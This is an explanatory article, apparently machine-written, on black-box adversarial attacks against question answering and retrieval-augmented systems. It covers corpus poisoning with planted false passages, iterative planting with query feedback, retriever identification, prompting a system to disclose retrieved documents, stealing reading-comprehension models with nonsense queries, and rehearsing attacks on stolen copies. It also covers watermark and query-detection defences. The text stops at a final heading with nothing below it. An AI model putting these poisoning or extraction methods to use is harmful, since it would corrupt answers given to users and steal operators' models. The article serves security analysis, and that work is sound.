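# Black-box adversarial attacks on question answering systems: what queries can and cannot reveal

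## Question answering systems and the terms of an attack

A question answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Web search services and company help desks run such systems, and a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next) now often writes the answer. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate attempt to make it answer wrongly or reveal something its operator keeps hidden. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters of the models involved, though researchers disagree about how much else the term "black-box" rules out. The attacker's basic power is what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls query access, which means the attacker can submit queries to a model and see what it returns.

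Research on these attacks covers three system designs, which differ in where the answer comes from. A reading-comprehension model receives a question and a passage, and finds the answer in the passage. SQuAD, a test set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, has this form. A language model can also answer without a passage, using information stored in its parameters during training, which researchers call parametric memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system first searches a document collection, called the corpus, and a language model then answers with the retrieved passages in its input.

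According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), RAG makes a system's knowledge easier to update and lets a reader trace an answer to its source. But the answer now depends on the content of outside documents and on the path by which they reach the model, and an attacker may be able to manipulate either. The language model also keeps its parametric memory, so a correct answer may come from a retrieved passage or from training, and the answer alone often doesn't show which.

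### From question to answer

Most of a RAG system is set up before anyone asks it a question. OpenAI's *Retrieval*, an undated guide for developers, describes a typical arrangement. The service splits each file into chunks of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and each chunk shares 400 tokens with the one before it. It then computes an embedding for each chunk, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Researchers usually use "passage" to mean a chunk like this, not a whole document.

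When a question arrives, some systems rewrite it before searching. One of OpenAI's examples turns "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" into "safety regulations for hazardous materials", which is a sensible search phrase but omits transport. This matters to an attacker because the search component may not receive the question as typed.

That component, the retriever, computes an embedding of the question and ranks the passages by how close their embeddings are to it. OpenAI illustrates this with the question "When did we go to the moon?" and three sentences. A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 gets a semantic similarity of 65%, one naming Neil Armstrong as the first man on the moon gets 43%, and one about eating a moon cake gets 28%. Scoring by shared keywords reverses the order, so the moon cake sentence comes first with 40% and the sentence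 that contains the answer gets zero. Many systems run both kinds of search and combine the rankings, so an outsider who assumes a pure embedding search may be wrong.

A second model, called a reranker, may then reorder the retriever's short list. Because the list is short, the reranker can compare passages more carefully. The system then keeps the k highest-ranked passages, the top-k, and places them in the language model's input along with the question and the operator's instructions. The language model writes an answer, and the interface may show citations to the files it is based on.

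OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, whose programming interface the company scheduled for shutdown on August 26, 2026, combined many of these steps in one product. The tool rewrote questions, broke complicated ones into several searches, searched by keyword and by meaning, reranked the results and by default passed at most 20 chunks to the model. The model also determined when to search, so some questions would never have led to a search of the corpus, and a user who saw only the answers could not have been sure which ones.

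### Which passages reach the model

Write $q$ for the question, $\mathcal{D}$ for the corpus and $p$ for a passage in it. An encoder $E$ turns text into an embedding, and a similarity function compares two embeddings. The score of a passage for a question is then

$$s(q,p) = \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q), E(p)\big).$$

A common choice for sim is cosine similarity, which for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is $u \cdot v / (\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, the cosine of the angle between them. Some retrievers use the plain dot product $u \cdot v$ instead, and some have one encoder for questions and another for passages. In every case the retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores:

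$$R_k(q,\mathcal{D}) = \operatorname{Top}_k \{\, s(q,p) : p \in \mathcal{D} \,\}.$$

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, writes the remaining step as $y = F(q, R_k(q,\mathcal{D}), P)$, where $F$ is the language model, $P$ the operator's instructions and $y$ the answer. The corpus enters this expression only through $R_k$, so a passage ranked $k+1$ for a given question has no influence on the answer.

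To illustrate the consequences, suppose the question is when a town's bridge opened, the corpus holds three passages, and $k = 2$. The scores are invented.

| Passage | What it contains | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The bridge's opening, dated 1931 | 0.82 |
| B | A history of the river crossings, with the same date | 0.74 |
| C | The ferry that ran before the bridge | 0.55 |

The model receives A and B, which agree, and should answer 1931. Now somebody adds a passage X, which falsely dates the opening to 1948 and scores 0.78. The top two become A and X, so the model no longer receives B, even though B's text and its score of 0.74 haven't changed. The model now has one passage for each date instead of two for 1931.

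To be retrieved, X had to outscore only the passage ranked $k$th, not the best one in the corpus. Here that meant scoring above 0.74, and at 0.70 it would have changed nothing. The threshold depends on $k$. If the system kept only one passage, X would need more than 0.82 and would fail. With $k = 3$ it would need only more than 0.55, but A and B would both be retrieved too, leaving X outnumbered. A larger $k$ thus makes it easier to get a passage to the model but probably makes that passage less likely to determine the answer.

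How hard it is to get a new passage retrieved depends much less on the size of the corpus than one might expect. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), an early study of false documents in RAG, used collections of about 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Nearly all of them are irrelevant to any one question, so a new passage competes only with the few on the same subject.

A reranker complicates this by cutting a first list of $k_1$ passages to a final list of $k_2$, as Tran and colleagues describe it. In the toy case, if the retriever passes on its top three passages (A, X and B) and the reranker ranks B above X, the model again receives A and B, although the retriever ranked X above B.

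The scores also depend on the question. Rewording a question changes its embedding, which can reorder the passages even if the corpus stays the same. A person who can only ask questions therefore has some influence over which passages the model receives, at least for their own questions. Changing what the system retrieves for other people's questions usually requires write access, the ability to add or alter documents that the system may fetch.

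### What an attacker is after

Surveys sort attackers' goals in different ways. NIST distinguishes integrity violations, in which a system performs against its intended objectives, from privacy compromises, in which it leaks restricted information. NIST's privacy category includes details of the model, such as its weights and architecture, as well as the data behind it. Both NIST and Xu and colleagues add attacks on availability, which stop a system from serving its users, and Tran and colleagues list biased answers separately. For question answering, most of these goals are either to learn something hidden or to cause a wrong answer.

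The hidden information might be which retriever the system uses, whether a particular document is in the corpus, or how the language model behaves on some type of question, in enough detail to build a copy. Any of these can be useful in itself. NIST gives the example of a medical study of a rare disease, where knowing that someone's record is in the data reveals something about their health. The motive can also be honest, as when a customer wants to check that a provider runs the model it advertises.

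Attackers can also use what they learn about a system to harm it later. NIST notes that model extraction, the recovery of a model's details from its outputs, is often "not an end goal but a step toward other attacks". Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *The TellTail of Embeddings*, make the same point about retrievers, and compare this step to the old practice of identifying a machine's operating system before choosing how to break in. Many published methods of corpus poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents so that a system retrieves them and answers wrongly, assume that the attacker knows which retriever the system uses.

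The toy case shows why that knowledge is useful. An attacker who doesn't know what the encoder $E$ is can write passage X but can't check its score. If they learn that $E$ is a model anyone can download, they can compute the score themselves, find that it is 0.70, and revise the text before placing it anywhere. They still have to estimate the bar of 0.74, which depends on the other passages in the corpus, and find a way to get X into the corpus. Identifying the retriever is not always necessary, since the black-box attacker in Zou and colleagues' study cannot send the system any questions.

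A surrogate, which NIST calls a substitute model, is a local model that the attacker trains or chooses to behave like the hidden target model and uses to develop the attack. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on. The query budget is the number of questions the attacker may send to the target.

Trials on a surrogate don't count against the query budget, which is much of the reason attackers use one. An operator can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, and according to NIST, reducing the number of queries is the main challenge for attackers who search for misleading inputs by trial and error against a black-box model. Budgets vary with the attacker's goal. Garra and colleagues, for example, allow about as many queries as there are candidate retrievers to tell apart.

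### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's stated goal was met. Everything hangs on what the goal was. In Zou and colleagues' study the attacker picks $M$ questions and, for each question $i$, a particular false answer $t_i$. If $y_i$ is the answer that the system gives under attack, then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = t_i\,],$$

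where the bracket counts 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Counting any wrong answer as a success is a looser standard, and it would credit an attack with errors that the system makes anyway. Before any attack, Zou and colleagues' default system, which ran on a 2023 Google language model, answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the chosen questions correctly on three test sets. By the looser standard, an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 17% to 30%. Requiring a specific false answer that the system is unlikely to produce by accident avoids most of this problem.

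Deciding whether two answers match is also difficult, because language models reply in sentences. Zou and colleagues count a match whenever the target answer appears somewhere in the reply. In the bridge example, a reply that the bridge opened in 1931, not in 1948 as one source says, would count as a success for the attacker because it contains 1948. They also had people check the replies by hand, a precaution worth looking for in any study that scores answers automatically.

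For a RAG system the single rate hides two separate events. The planted passage has to reach the top-k, and the language model then has to change its answer because of it. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Since a passage outside the top-k cannot affect the answer, the chance of success is approximately a product:

$$\Pr(\text{success}) \approx \Pr(\text{retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{answer changed} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

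Suppose an attacker tries 100 questions. In one system, the planted passage is among the top-k retrieved for 80 of them, and the answer changes for 60 of those 80. In another, the planted passage is retrieved for only 60, and the answer changes for all of them. The success rate is 60% in both cases, but the systems have different weaknesses. The second system's retriever keeps out more of the planted passages, but its language model gives the changed answer whenever one is retrieved. A defence that made the model less likely to follow planted passages could therefore help the second system much more.

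The two conditions can also conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would rank very high but contain no claim, while a persuasive false account might use words too different from the question's for the retriever to find it.

Studies often report retrieval separately from the final answer. Zou and colleagues give precision, the share of the top-k that consists of planted passages, and recall, the share of the planted passages that reached the top-k. Neither figure is the probability that at least one planted passage reached the top-k. Their generation condition requires the model to give the false answer when the planted passage is the only one in its input. In the toy case, X shares the model's input with A, and a passage that produces the false answer on its own may not do so next to one that contradicts it.

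The split is not useful for the other two designs. A reading-comprehension model always has its passage, so the only question is how the attack affects the answer, and a model that answers from parametric memory retrieves nothing.

Attacks that aim to learn something are scored differently, usually by the share of correct identifications or guesses. Garra and colleagues let their attacker name a retriever, declare that it is none of the candidates, or abstain for lack of confidence. The reported rate can change considerably depending on whether abstentions count as failures or are left out of the total, even though the attacker learned the same thing.

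## What "black-box" means: interfaces, prior knowledge and write access

Two attacks labelled "black-box" can have the same success rate but need very different access to their targets. In Zou and colleagues' black-box setting, the attacker cannot query the retriever. Tran and colleagues define black-box access to a retriever as the ability to send it queries and see which documents it returns. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) adopt Zou and colleagues' threat model in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, but write that the attacker cannot "directly" query the retriever. This leaves it unclear whether the attacker may query it indirectly by asking the whole system a question.

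Published attacks differ in what the target's interface returns, what the attacker knows before querying the system, and whether the attacker can write to the corpus. These conditions are independent. For example, an attacker who has read every document in the corpus may still see only the system's answers. Write access doesn't require prior knowledge either, since an attacker who knows nothing about the system may be able to edit a website that it indexes.

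### What the interface returns

The terms for this distinction come from research on image classifiers, which assign pictures to categories. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) sorted attacks by the information the attacker uses, which they objected that the common term "oracle attack" didn't convey. A score-based attack uses the model's numerical confidence in its possible outputs. A decision-based attack uses only the final decision, such as the category or, in speech recognition, the transcribed sentence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, still divides black-box attacks this way.

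Scores are useful because they reveal partial progress. Write $c(x)$ for the model's confidence in the correct output on input $x$. The attacker changes the input by a small amount $\mu$ in some direction $u$, queries the model again and computes

$$\frac{c(x+\mu u)-c(x)}{\mu},$$

which estimates how quickly the confidence changes in that direction. With enough directions, the attacker can approximate the gradient that somebody with the parameters would compute exactly. Random search is simpler: the attacker tries a change, keeps it if $c$ falls, and otherwise discards it.

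Neither method works in this form when the attacker sees only decisions, because a small change usually leaves the decision the same. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts with an image that the model already misclassifies. It moves that image towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified. This produces a misclassified image close to the original without using any scores.

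For a language model, the scores are token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token. Suppose that rewording the question about the bridge lowers the probability of "1931" from 0.95 to 0.60, but the system still answers 1931. An attacker who sees token probabilities learns that the rewording helped and can build on it, while one who sees only the unchanged answer can't tell that it had any effect.

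Researchers disagree on whether an attacker who sees these probabilities is still a black-box attacker. Image researchers routinely classify score-based attacks as black-box. Tran and colleagues classify access to token probabilities as "gray-box", an intermediate category. *InceptionRAG* (2026), which plants false documents, excludes such access from what it calls a strict black-box setting.

Retrieval adds outputs that an image classifier doesn't have. Garra and colleagues distinguish an interface that returns the full ranking of passages, as some search services do, from one that returns the top-k in no particular order and one that returns only the answer. In the bridge example, passages A, B and C score 0.82, 0.74 and 0.55, and the system keeps two. Suppose an attacker adds passage X, which scores 0.50, and then revises it to score 0.60. In a full ranking, X moves from fourth place to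 third, so the attacker knows the revision helped. An unordered top-two list contains A and B both times. It changes only once X passes 0.74, and the answer may not change even then, because A still contradicts X.

Recent work on RAG uses "black-box" for almost this whole range. *GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) studies systems that retrieve from a graph of linked facts, and gives its black-box attacker the rankings or the top-k. *KidnapRAG* (2026) studies agentic RAG, in which the language model plans its own searches. Its attacker sees more, because the interface displays intermediate reasoning steps, the search queries, the retrieved content and its sources. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the attacker tries to copy the corpus through an interface that returns only final answers.

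More feedback doesn't always make an attack stronger, though. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK* and found only one designed for interfaces that return scores for a few top categories, although real services often work that way. They built a new one and allowed it 100,000 queries. It beat the earlier one but mostly did worse than an existing attack that used only the predicted category. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so this result reflects the methods available in 2023 more than the value of scores.

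### What the attacker knows beforehand

Suya and colleagues also classify attackers by how far their initial data overlaps with the target's training data and whether it is enough to train a useful surrogate. They count a downloaded model as knowledge too, because a model trained on data like the target's provides much of the benefit of that data even if the attacker doesn't have the data.

An attacker may know something about a question answering system's topic, documents or components. *ALDEN* (2026), on extracting private text from a RAG system, describes two attackers who use the same interface. One knows the domain of the data and seeks particular kinds of content, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The other doesn't know the domain and tries to collect as many different passages as possible. Because the attackers also have different goals, comparing their success rates wouldn't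 show how much knowing the domain helps.

Garra and colleagues' attacker has a list of candidate retrievers and can run each of them. Where a candidate's parameters are public, the attacker also has white-box access to that candidate and can compute gradients through it. Access to the target is still black-box, because those gradients describe the target only if it uses the same model, which is what the attacker is trying to find out.

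Assuming that the attacker knows the documents is a much bigger assumption. Tran and colleagues think a realistic attacker can insert documents but cannot read the existing ones. *The Silent Saboteur* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes the attacker can read the corpus, which is plausible for a public encyclopedia but much less so for a company's internal files.

Even the least informed attackers in this literature usually know the question. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a test of layered defences, describes an attacker who knows "only the target question" and can write to the corpus. But the system may not retrieve a document planted for one wording when a user chooses another. *ToxicRAG* (2026), whose attacker plants one document per question, is unusually careful in describing what the attacker knows. It describes the setting as black-box towards the system's components, "not as knowledge-free",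 because the attacker knows the target questions and uses a separate language model to write and check the documents.

### Whether the attacker can write

Changing other people's answers usually requires write access, so most attackers who want to cause wrong answers have some form of it, though what they can do with it varies.

The attacker in *ToxicRAG* can append documents but cannot delete or alter existing ones. The study does not examine whether any real deployment would allow even appending. The attacker in *KidnapRAG* publishes pages that a search service may index, but cannot control whether or when the target retrieves them. *TriShieldRAG* assumes a corpus open to several parties, such as a wiki or a collection of user-submitted files. It also points out that FAISS, a software library for searching embeddings, does not track who owns a document or who may add one. The operator has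 to enforce such permissions elsewhere in the system.

When an attacker can plant passages matters as much as how many they can plant. Suppose a planted passage has a 5% chance of changing the answer. An attacker who plants one and never sees the result succeeds 5% of the time. Another attacker can ask the question after planting a passage and plant a different one if the answer hasn't changed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. Both attackers write equally good passages, so the difference comes entirely from combining write access with queries. A real attacker would probably do better still by learning from the failures.

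### Four adversaries, and the missing line

In *RAG Security and Privacy*, Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025) offer what they believe is the first formal threat model for RAG. They classify attackers by both their access to the model and their knowledge of the data, meaning the language model's training data, the corpus, or both.

| Access to the model | No prior knowledge of the data | Partial or full knowledge of the data |
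| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries and outputs only | Unaware Observer | Aware Observer |
| Parameters or other internals | Unaware Insider | Aware Insider |

They rank the Unaware Observer as the weakest of the four and the Aware Insider as the strongest. The order of the other two depends on the attacker's goal. For example, an Aware Observer who knows part of a hospital's records might be better able to test whether a particular patient's file is in the corpus than an Unaware Insider who can inspect the retriever but has never seen a record.

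The scheme leaves out write access. Arzanipour and colleagues define poisoning as replacing the corpus $\mathcal{D}$ with $\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$, where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$ is the set of planted documents, but they don't say which of the four adversaries can do this. They do say that any of the four may attempt membership inference (deciding whether a given document is in the corpus), and that attempts to make a system repeat its documents typically come from the two Observers.

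This omission can make the ranking of adversaries wrong. An Unaware Observer who can edit a wiki that the system indexes may be able to change other people's answers, while an Aware Insider who can inspect everything but alter nothing cannot. Adding write access as a third dimension would give eight adversaries, but the scheme would still be coarse because it treats all outputs alike, whether the system returns a full ranking or only an answer.

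They also define a successful poisoning more loosely than Zou and colleagues do, requiring only that the system retrieve a planted document. In the bridge example, the attack would count as successful once X entered the top two, even if the system then answered 1931.

### The label tested on four attackers

The table below lists the assumptions behind four published methods. PoisonedRAG plants false documents. ReGENT (Song and colleagues) swaps words in a document for synonyms until the system retrieves it and changes its answer. RIPRAG (Lv, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model by trial and error to write false documents. TellTail identifies the retriever.

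| Method | What the attacker sees | What the attacker knows beforehand | What the attacker can write |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues | Nothing from the retriever or the language model | The target questions, but not the corpus | A few documents per question |
| ReGENT, by Song and colleagues | Answers, and which documents the system retrieved, without their order | The existing documents | One altered copy of a document; no changes to existing ones |
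| RIPRAG, by Lv and colleagues | Answers | That the system answers questions by retrieving from a database | Documents for each question, repeatedly |
| TellTail, by Garra and colleagues | A full ranking, an unordered top-k or answers only, depending on the interface | Candidate retrievers, and often the system's domain | Nothing |

Song and colleagues call their setting "decision-based", using the older term more broadly. Their attacker observes two decisions, the answer and the choice of documents, and the choice of documents reveals a good deal about the retriever. The attacker collects the retrieved documents by prompting the target to disclose them. An interface's output can therefore depend partly on what a user can get the language model to repeat.

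The method also seems to need knowledge and access that the stated threat model omits. During training, Song and colleagues combine a surrogate retriever with the target system's own language model and measure how strongly that model relies on a document they assume the system has already retrieved. An ordinary user cannot choose which passages the model receives, so an attacker would probably have to know which language model the target uses and run it separately.

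Lv and colleagues criticize earlier black-box research for using "relatively weak settings", meaning ones that give the attacker too many advantages. They say the LIAR method attacks a black-box language model but has white-box access to the retriever. Topic-FlipRAG prepares its documents on a public retriever that differs from the target's, and they call this "essentially still a white-box method". They describe their own attack as truly black-box because it learns only from the target's outputs.

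They are right that calling the whole system a black box is misleading if the attacker has the retriever's parameters, however well hidden the language model is. The objection to surrogates is much weaker. Preparing an attack on a local model is one of the oldest black-box techniques, and Brendel and colleagues list it among attacks that need no information about the target model itself. Tran and colleagues' term "gray-box" is defensible, but "white-box" is not, because the attacker never has the target's parameters.

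Lv and colleagues' attacker, too, has more than minimal access. They define a black-box attacker as one who gets information only through inputs and outputs, but theirs can also add documents to the database. They acknowledge that training typically takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting documents and asking questions, which an operator might well notice. Zou and colleagues' attacker knows more about the target at the outset but never sees a reply, so neither attacker is simply weaker than the other.

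Lv and colleagues report higher success rates for RIPRAG than for PoisonedRAG, but only RIPRAG's attacker receives feedback. When they removed the reward for a successful attack from RIPRAG's training, its success rate fell to about PoisonedRAG's level on one question set and below it on the other two, which suggests that much of the advantage came from access to the target. Suya and colleagues found a similar problem in image research, where some papers had compared a new attack with an older one designed for a more restricted attacker. When they let one of the older attacks use surrogate models, the newer attack's claimed advantage disappeared.

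Even "strong" and "weak" are used inconsistently. Zou and colleagues call their black-box setting "a very strong threat model" because it restricts the attacker so much, while *GraphRAG-LTM* calls an attacker stronger the more access it has. A success rate therefore means little unless the paper states what the attacker saw, knew and could write.

Of the four attackers in the table, only TellTail's has query-only access. The attackers in *Connect the Dots* and *ALDEN* have it too, and all three want to learn something hidden. If only employees can edit a company help desk's documents, any customer could still attempt these three attacks. The success rates of PoisonedRAG, ReGENT and RIPRAG would mainly indicate what a dishonest employee could do.

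## Copying the answering model from its outputs

Any customer who can question a help desk can also save its answers, and with enough of them may be able to train a copy of the model that produced them. A functional copy gives much the same answers as the original, though its parameters may be entirely different. Exact recovery means finding some or all of the original's parameters. *JudgeStealer* (2026), which copies language models that grade other models' work, divides earlier attacks into the same two categories.

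*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a functional copy's accuracy, which means performing as well as the target on some kind of data, from its fidelity, which means giving the same output as the target on every input. If the town bridge dates from 1931 but the target answers 1948, an accurate copy would answer 1931 and a faithful one would answer 1948. Accuracy is enough for someone who wants a cheap replacement for a paid service, but rehearsing an attack requires fidelity, because the rehearsal helps only if the copy fails where the target does.

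### A reading-comprehension model copied with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) ran the classic experiment on question answering in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*. They copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google had released for anyone to download. Developers commonly fine-tuned BERT by adding a small output layer and training the result on examples of their own task. An attacker could download BERT too but would lack the training examples. Krishna and colleagues tested whether the answers of the victim (this literature's word for the target model) could replace those examples.

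The victim model was the larger version of BERT, fine-tuned on the training questions from SQuAD 1.1. The user supplied a paragraph and a question, and the model returned a span of words from the paragraph. The attacker generated queries in one of two ways. In the WIKI method, a program drew 5 to 15 random words from a real Wikipedia paragraph, put a word such as "what" or "where" in front and added a question mark, so the paragraph made sense but the question didn't. In the RANDOM method, the paragraph was nonsense too, made of words drawn according to how often they occur on Wikipedia.

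The victim model answered even nonsensical questions. For a paragraph about a rock album, one WIKI question strung together words like "lists", "feature" and "prominent", and the victim returned "must have". The attacker sent 87,599 queries of this sort, as many as SQuAD has training questions, and fine-tuned a fresh BERT on the replies. Krishna and colleagues estimated the cost at about $115, using Google's prices for other kinds of text analysis because Google sold no such question answering service.

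They scored the copies on real SQuAD questions with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $P$ is the share of the model's answer that appears in the reference answer, and $R$ the share of the reference answer that appears in the model's, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

When the reference is "May 1931" and the model answers "1931", $P$ is 1, $R$ is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3. Papers average F1 over all questions and multiply by 100. The victim scored 90.6, and the copies scored as follows.

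| Queries used to train the copy | About 8,760 | 87,599 | About 876,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WIKI | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| RANDOM | 60.6 | 79.1 | 85.8 |

The WIKI copy cost about as much as a cheap phone and reached 95% of the victim's score, even though none of its training questions made sense. Using ten times as many queries closed most of the remaining gap.

The copies matched the victim's answers much less closely than their accuracy suggests. On real SQuAD questions, the WIKI copy had an F1 of 86.6 against the victim's answers and 86.1 against the correct answers, so it had picked up few of the victim's particular mistakes. On new WIKI-style queries, the kind it was trained on, its F1 against the victim's answers was only 59.2. The RANDOM copy scored 50.5 on new queries of the kind it was trained on.

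### Why nonsense was enough

People could make little sense of the queries. Krishna and colleagues trained five victim models that differed only in their random starting values, picked nonsense queries on which all five agreed, and asked annotators to answer them. The annotators gave the victims' exact answer for 23% of WIKI queries and 22% of RANDOM queries, whereas they matched the reference answers on 77% of real SQuAD questions. On the nonsense queries, they mostly picked names and other entities by looking for words that the question shared with the paragraph.

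The five victims also often disagreed with each other. Their answers matched with an average F1 of 90.4 on real test questions, but only 53.0 on WIKI queries and 41.2 on RANDOM ones. Many replies to nonsense must therefore depend on chance differences between training runs. Copies trained on queries where the victims agreed did clearly better than copies trained on the same number of queries chosen at random, presumably because those replies reflect what all five had learned from SQuAD.

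The attack's success seems to have depended most on BERT itself. Krishna and colleagues repeated the attack with QANet, a small reading-comprehension model without BERT's general training on text. When QANet learned from the victim's answers to real SQuAD questions, it scored 79.5, compared with 79.6 when it learned from the human-written answers. With WIKI queries it scored only 58.9, and with RANDOM ones 55.9. A model that already represents language well apparently needs only to learn what the task is, and it can learn that even from garbled questions. Starting from XLNet, a stronger public model than the victim's, raised the WIKI copy's score from 86.1 to 89.2. An attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim is built on, and benefits whenever someone publishes a better one.

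Copying the model in this experiment was easier than copying the language model in a RAG system, because the attacker wrote the passage and so knew the victim's whole input. A RAG user writes only the question and may never see the retrieved passages. A copy trained only on those questions and answers would have to memorize facts that the original got from the passages. The attacker can reduce this problem if the interface shows the retrieved text.

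### Detecting and marking copies

Krishna and colleagues also tested two countermeasures. The first was a classifier that flagged nonsensical queries so that the service could return random answers to them. They called this membership classification, but it is unrelated to finding out which documents a corpus holds. The classifier identified nonsense with 98.8% to 99.9% accuracy on SQuAD, including kinds of nonsense it had not been trained on. But it can't stop an attacker who collects real questions, and it may give random answers to honest users who ask unusual ones.

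The other countermeasure was a watermark. The service deliberately answers 0.1% of queries wrongly and records those queries and its answers. A copy may memorize the wrong answers, and if its owner offers it to the public, the original provider can ask it the recorded questions and check whether it gives the same wrong answers. A copy trained for ten passes over the data reproduced 74.7% of the planted answers exactly, while a copy trained without watermarks reproduced none.

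But with three passes, the usual amount in these experiments, the figure was 5.7%, or about five of the roughly 88 planted answers (0.1% of 87,599 queries). The attacker has no reason to train for longer, because the three-pass copy also had the higher F1, 86.3 against 84.8 for the copy trained longer. A watermark also doesn't prevent copying, and it is useless if the attacker keeps the copy private.

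### Rehearsing an attack on the copy

A copy gives the attacker a probability for every possible answer, which the victim's interface may withhold. Nizar and Kobren (2020), in *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks*, used these probabilities to make reading-comprehension models fail. They used the WIKI and RANDOM methods to copy a victim built on the smaller version of BERT. On a sample of 1,000 SQuAD questions, the victim scored 89.9, the WIKI copy 83.6, and the RANDOM copy 75.8.

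They then ran AddAny, an attack that Jia and Liang had published in 2017. AddAny appends ten random words to the passage and swaps them one at a time. At each step it keeps the swap that most reduces the expected score

$$\sum_s \Pr(s)\, F_1(s, s^*),$$

where $s$ ranges over the answers the model might give and $s^*$ is the correct one. The added words are usually gibberish, so the correct answer to the question doesn't change. The search normally stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no word with $s^*$.

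That stopping rule is a problem when the attacker searches on a copy. Suppose the copy now gives "the ferry" a probability of 0.35 and "1931" 0.33. AddAny would stop there, but the victim differs slightly from the copy and may still answer "1931". Nizar and Kobren's version, AddAny-kBest, therefore continues until none of the copy's $k$ most probable answers shares a word with the correct one.

| Attack | F1 of the copy | F1 of the victim |
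| --- | --- | --- |
| None (WIKI copy) | 83.6 | 89.9 |
| AddAny, prepared on the WIKI copy | 9.7 | 68.3 |
| AddAny-kBest, prepared on the WIKI copy | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| AddAny, prepared on the RANDOM copy | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| AddAny-kBest, prepared on the RANDOM copy | 3.6 | 52.2 |
| AddSent, which needs no copy | – | 53.2 |

Both versions of AddAny lowered the copy's score by about the same amount, but the kBest version lowered the victim's score by almost 26 points more than the other version. The copy's quality also affected how well attacks transferred. Attacks prepared on the RANDOM copy transferred less well than those prepared on the WIKI copy, even though the RANDOM copy was easier to fool.

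AddSent, also by Jia and Liang, appends a sentence that resembles the question but contains a wrong answer. It tries several candidate sentences on the victim and uses the most damaging one. AddAny-kBest with the WIKI copy lowered the victim's score by about 11 points more than AddSent did. The two attacks succeeded on partly different questions, and together they reduced the score to 31.9.

AddAny-kBest left the victim with an F1 of zero on 606 of the 1,000 questions. The average F1 before the attack was 89.9, so at most 101 questions could already have scored zero, and the attack caused at least 505 of the zeros. Ordinary AddAny, using the victim's own probabilities, reduced the average to 5.9. The attack through the copy thus did a little over half of the damage that direct access would have allowed. In a RAG system, an attacker would also need write access to append words to a passage,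 which the user of a reading-comprehension service already has.

### Victims that decline to answer

Nizar and Kobren's WIKI copy reached only 57.9 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, a version of the test in which a third of the training questions have no answer in the paragraph and the model should say so. They attribute the low score to the victim's replies, since the victim gave no answer to most of the randomly generated questions.

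Krishna and colleagues had encountered the same problem earlier. Their SQuAD 2.0 victim model classified 78.6% of WIKI queries and 97.2% of RANDOM queries as unanswerable.

| Model | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | All questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victim | 82.1 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| WIKI copy | 67.6 | 61.1 | 64.3 |
| RANDOM copy | 26.6 | 70.9 | 48.8 |

The last column is the unweighted average of the other two, so half of the test questions must be unanswerable. A program that replied "no answer" to everything would therefore score about 50, slightly more than the RANDOM copy. If Nizar and Kobren's test questions were split the same way, their score of 57.9 was only about eight points higher than that program's would be.

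An attacker learns from a reply only to the extent that they couldn't have predicted it. In information theory, an outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. When 97.2% of replies are "no answer", each of them carries about 0.04 bits. A 100-word paragraph has 5,050 possible spans, so if all were equally likely, a reply containing one would carry about 12 bits. Real spans aren't equally likely, and not every bit is useful, but the difference is still very large. A copy trained mostly on refusals also refuses too often, which fits the RANDOM copy's poor score on answerable questions.

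Yes-or-no questions similarly limit the attacker, because a reply can carry at most one bit on average. On BoolQ, a set of such questions, Krishna and colleagues' victim model scored 76.1%, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. The WIKI copy scored 66.8% with 9,427 queries. With fifty times as many queries, at an estimated cost of $516, it scored 72.7%. Removing the victim's confidence in each reply lowered the copy's score with 9,427 queries only slightly, to 66.0%.

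Refusals mostly make the attack more expensive. To collect as many answered questions as before, a WIKI attacker would need about 4.7 times as many queries, which would cost about $540 instead of $115 at the earlier prices. A RANDOM attacker would need about 36 times as many. Krishna and colleagues point out that the attacker can discard most of the refusals before training. Refusals also wouldn't do much to slow an attacker who asks sensible questions about sensible paragraphs, because the victim has to answer those to be useful.

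### A surrogate without any queries

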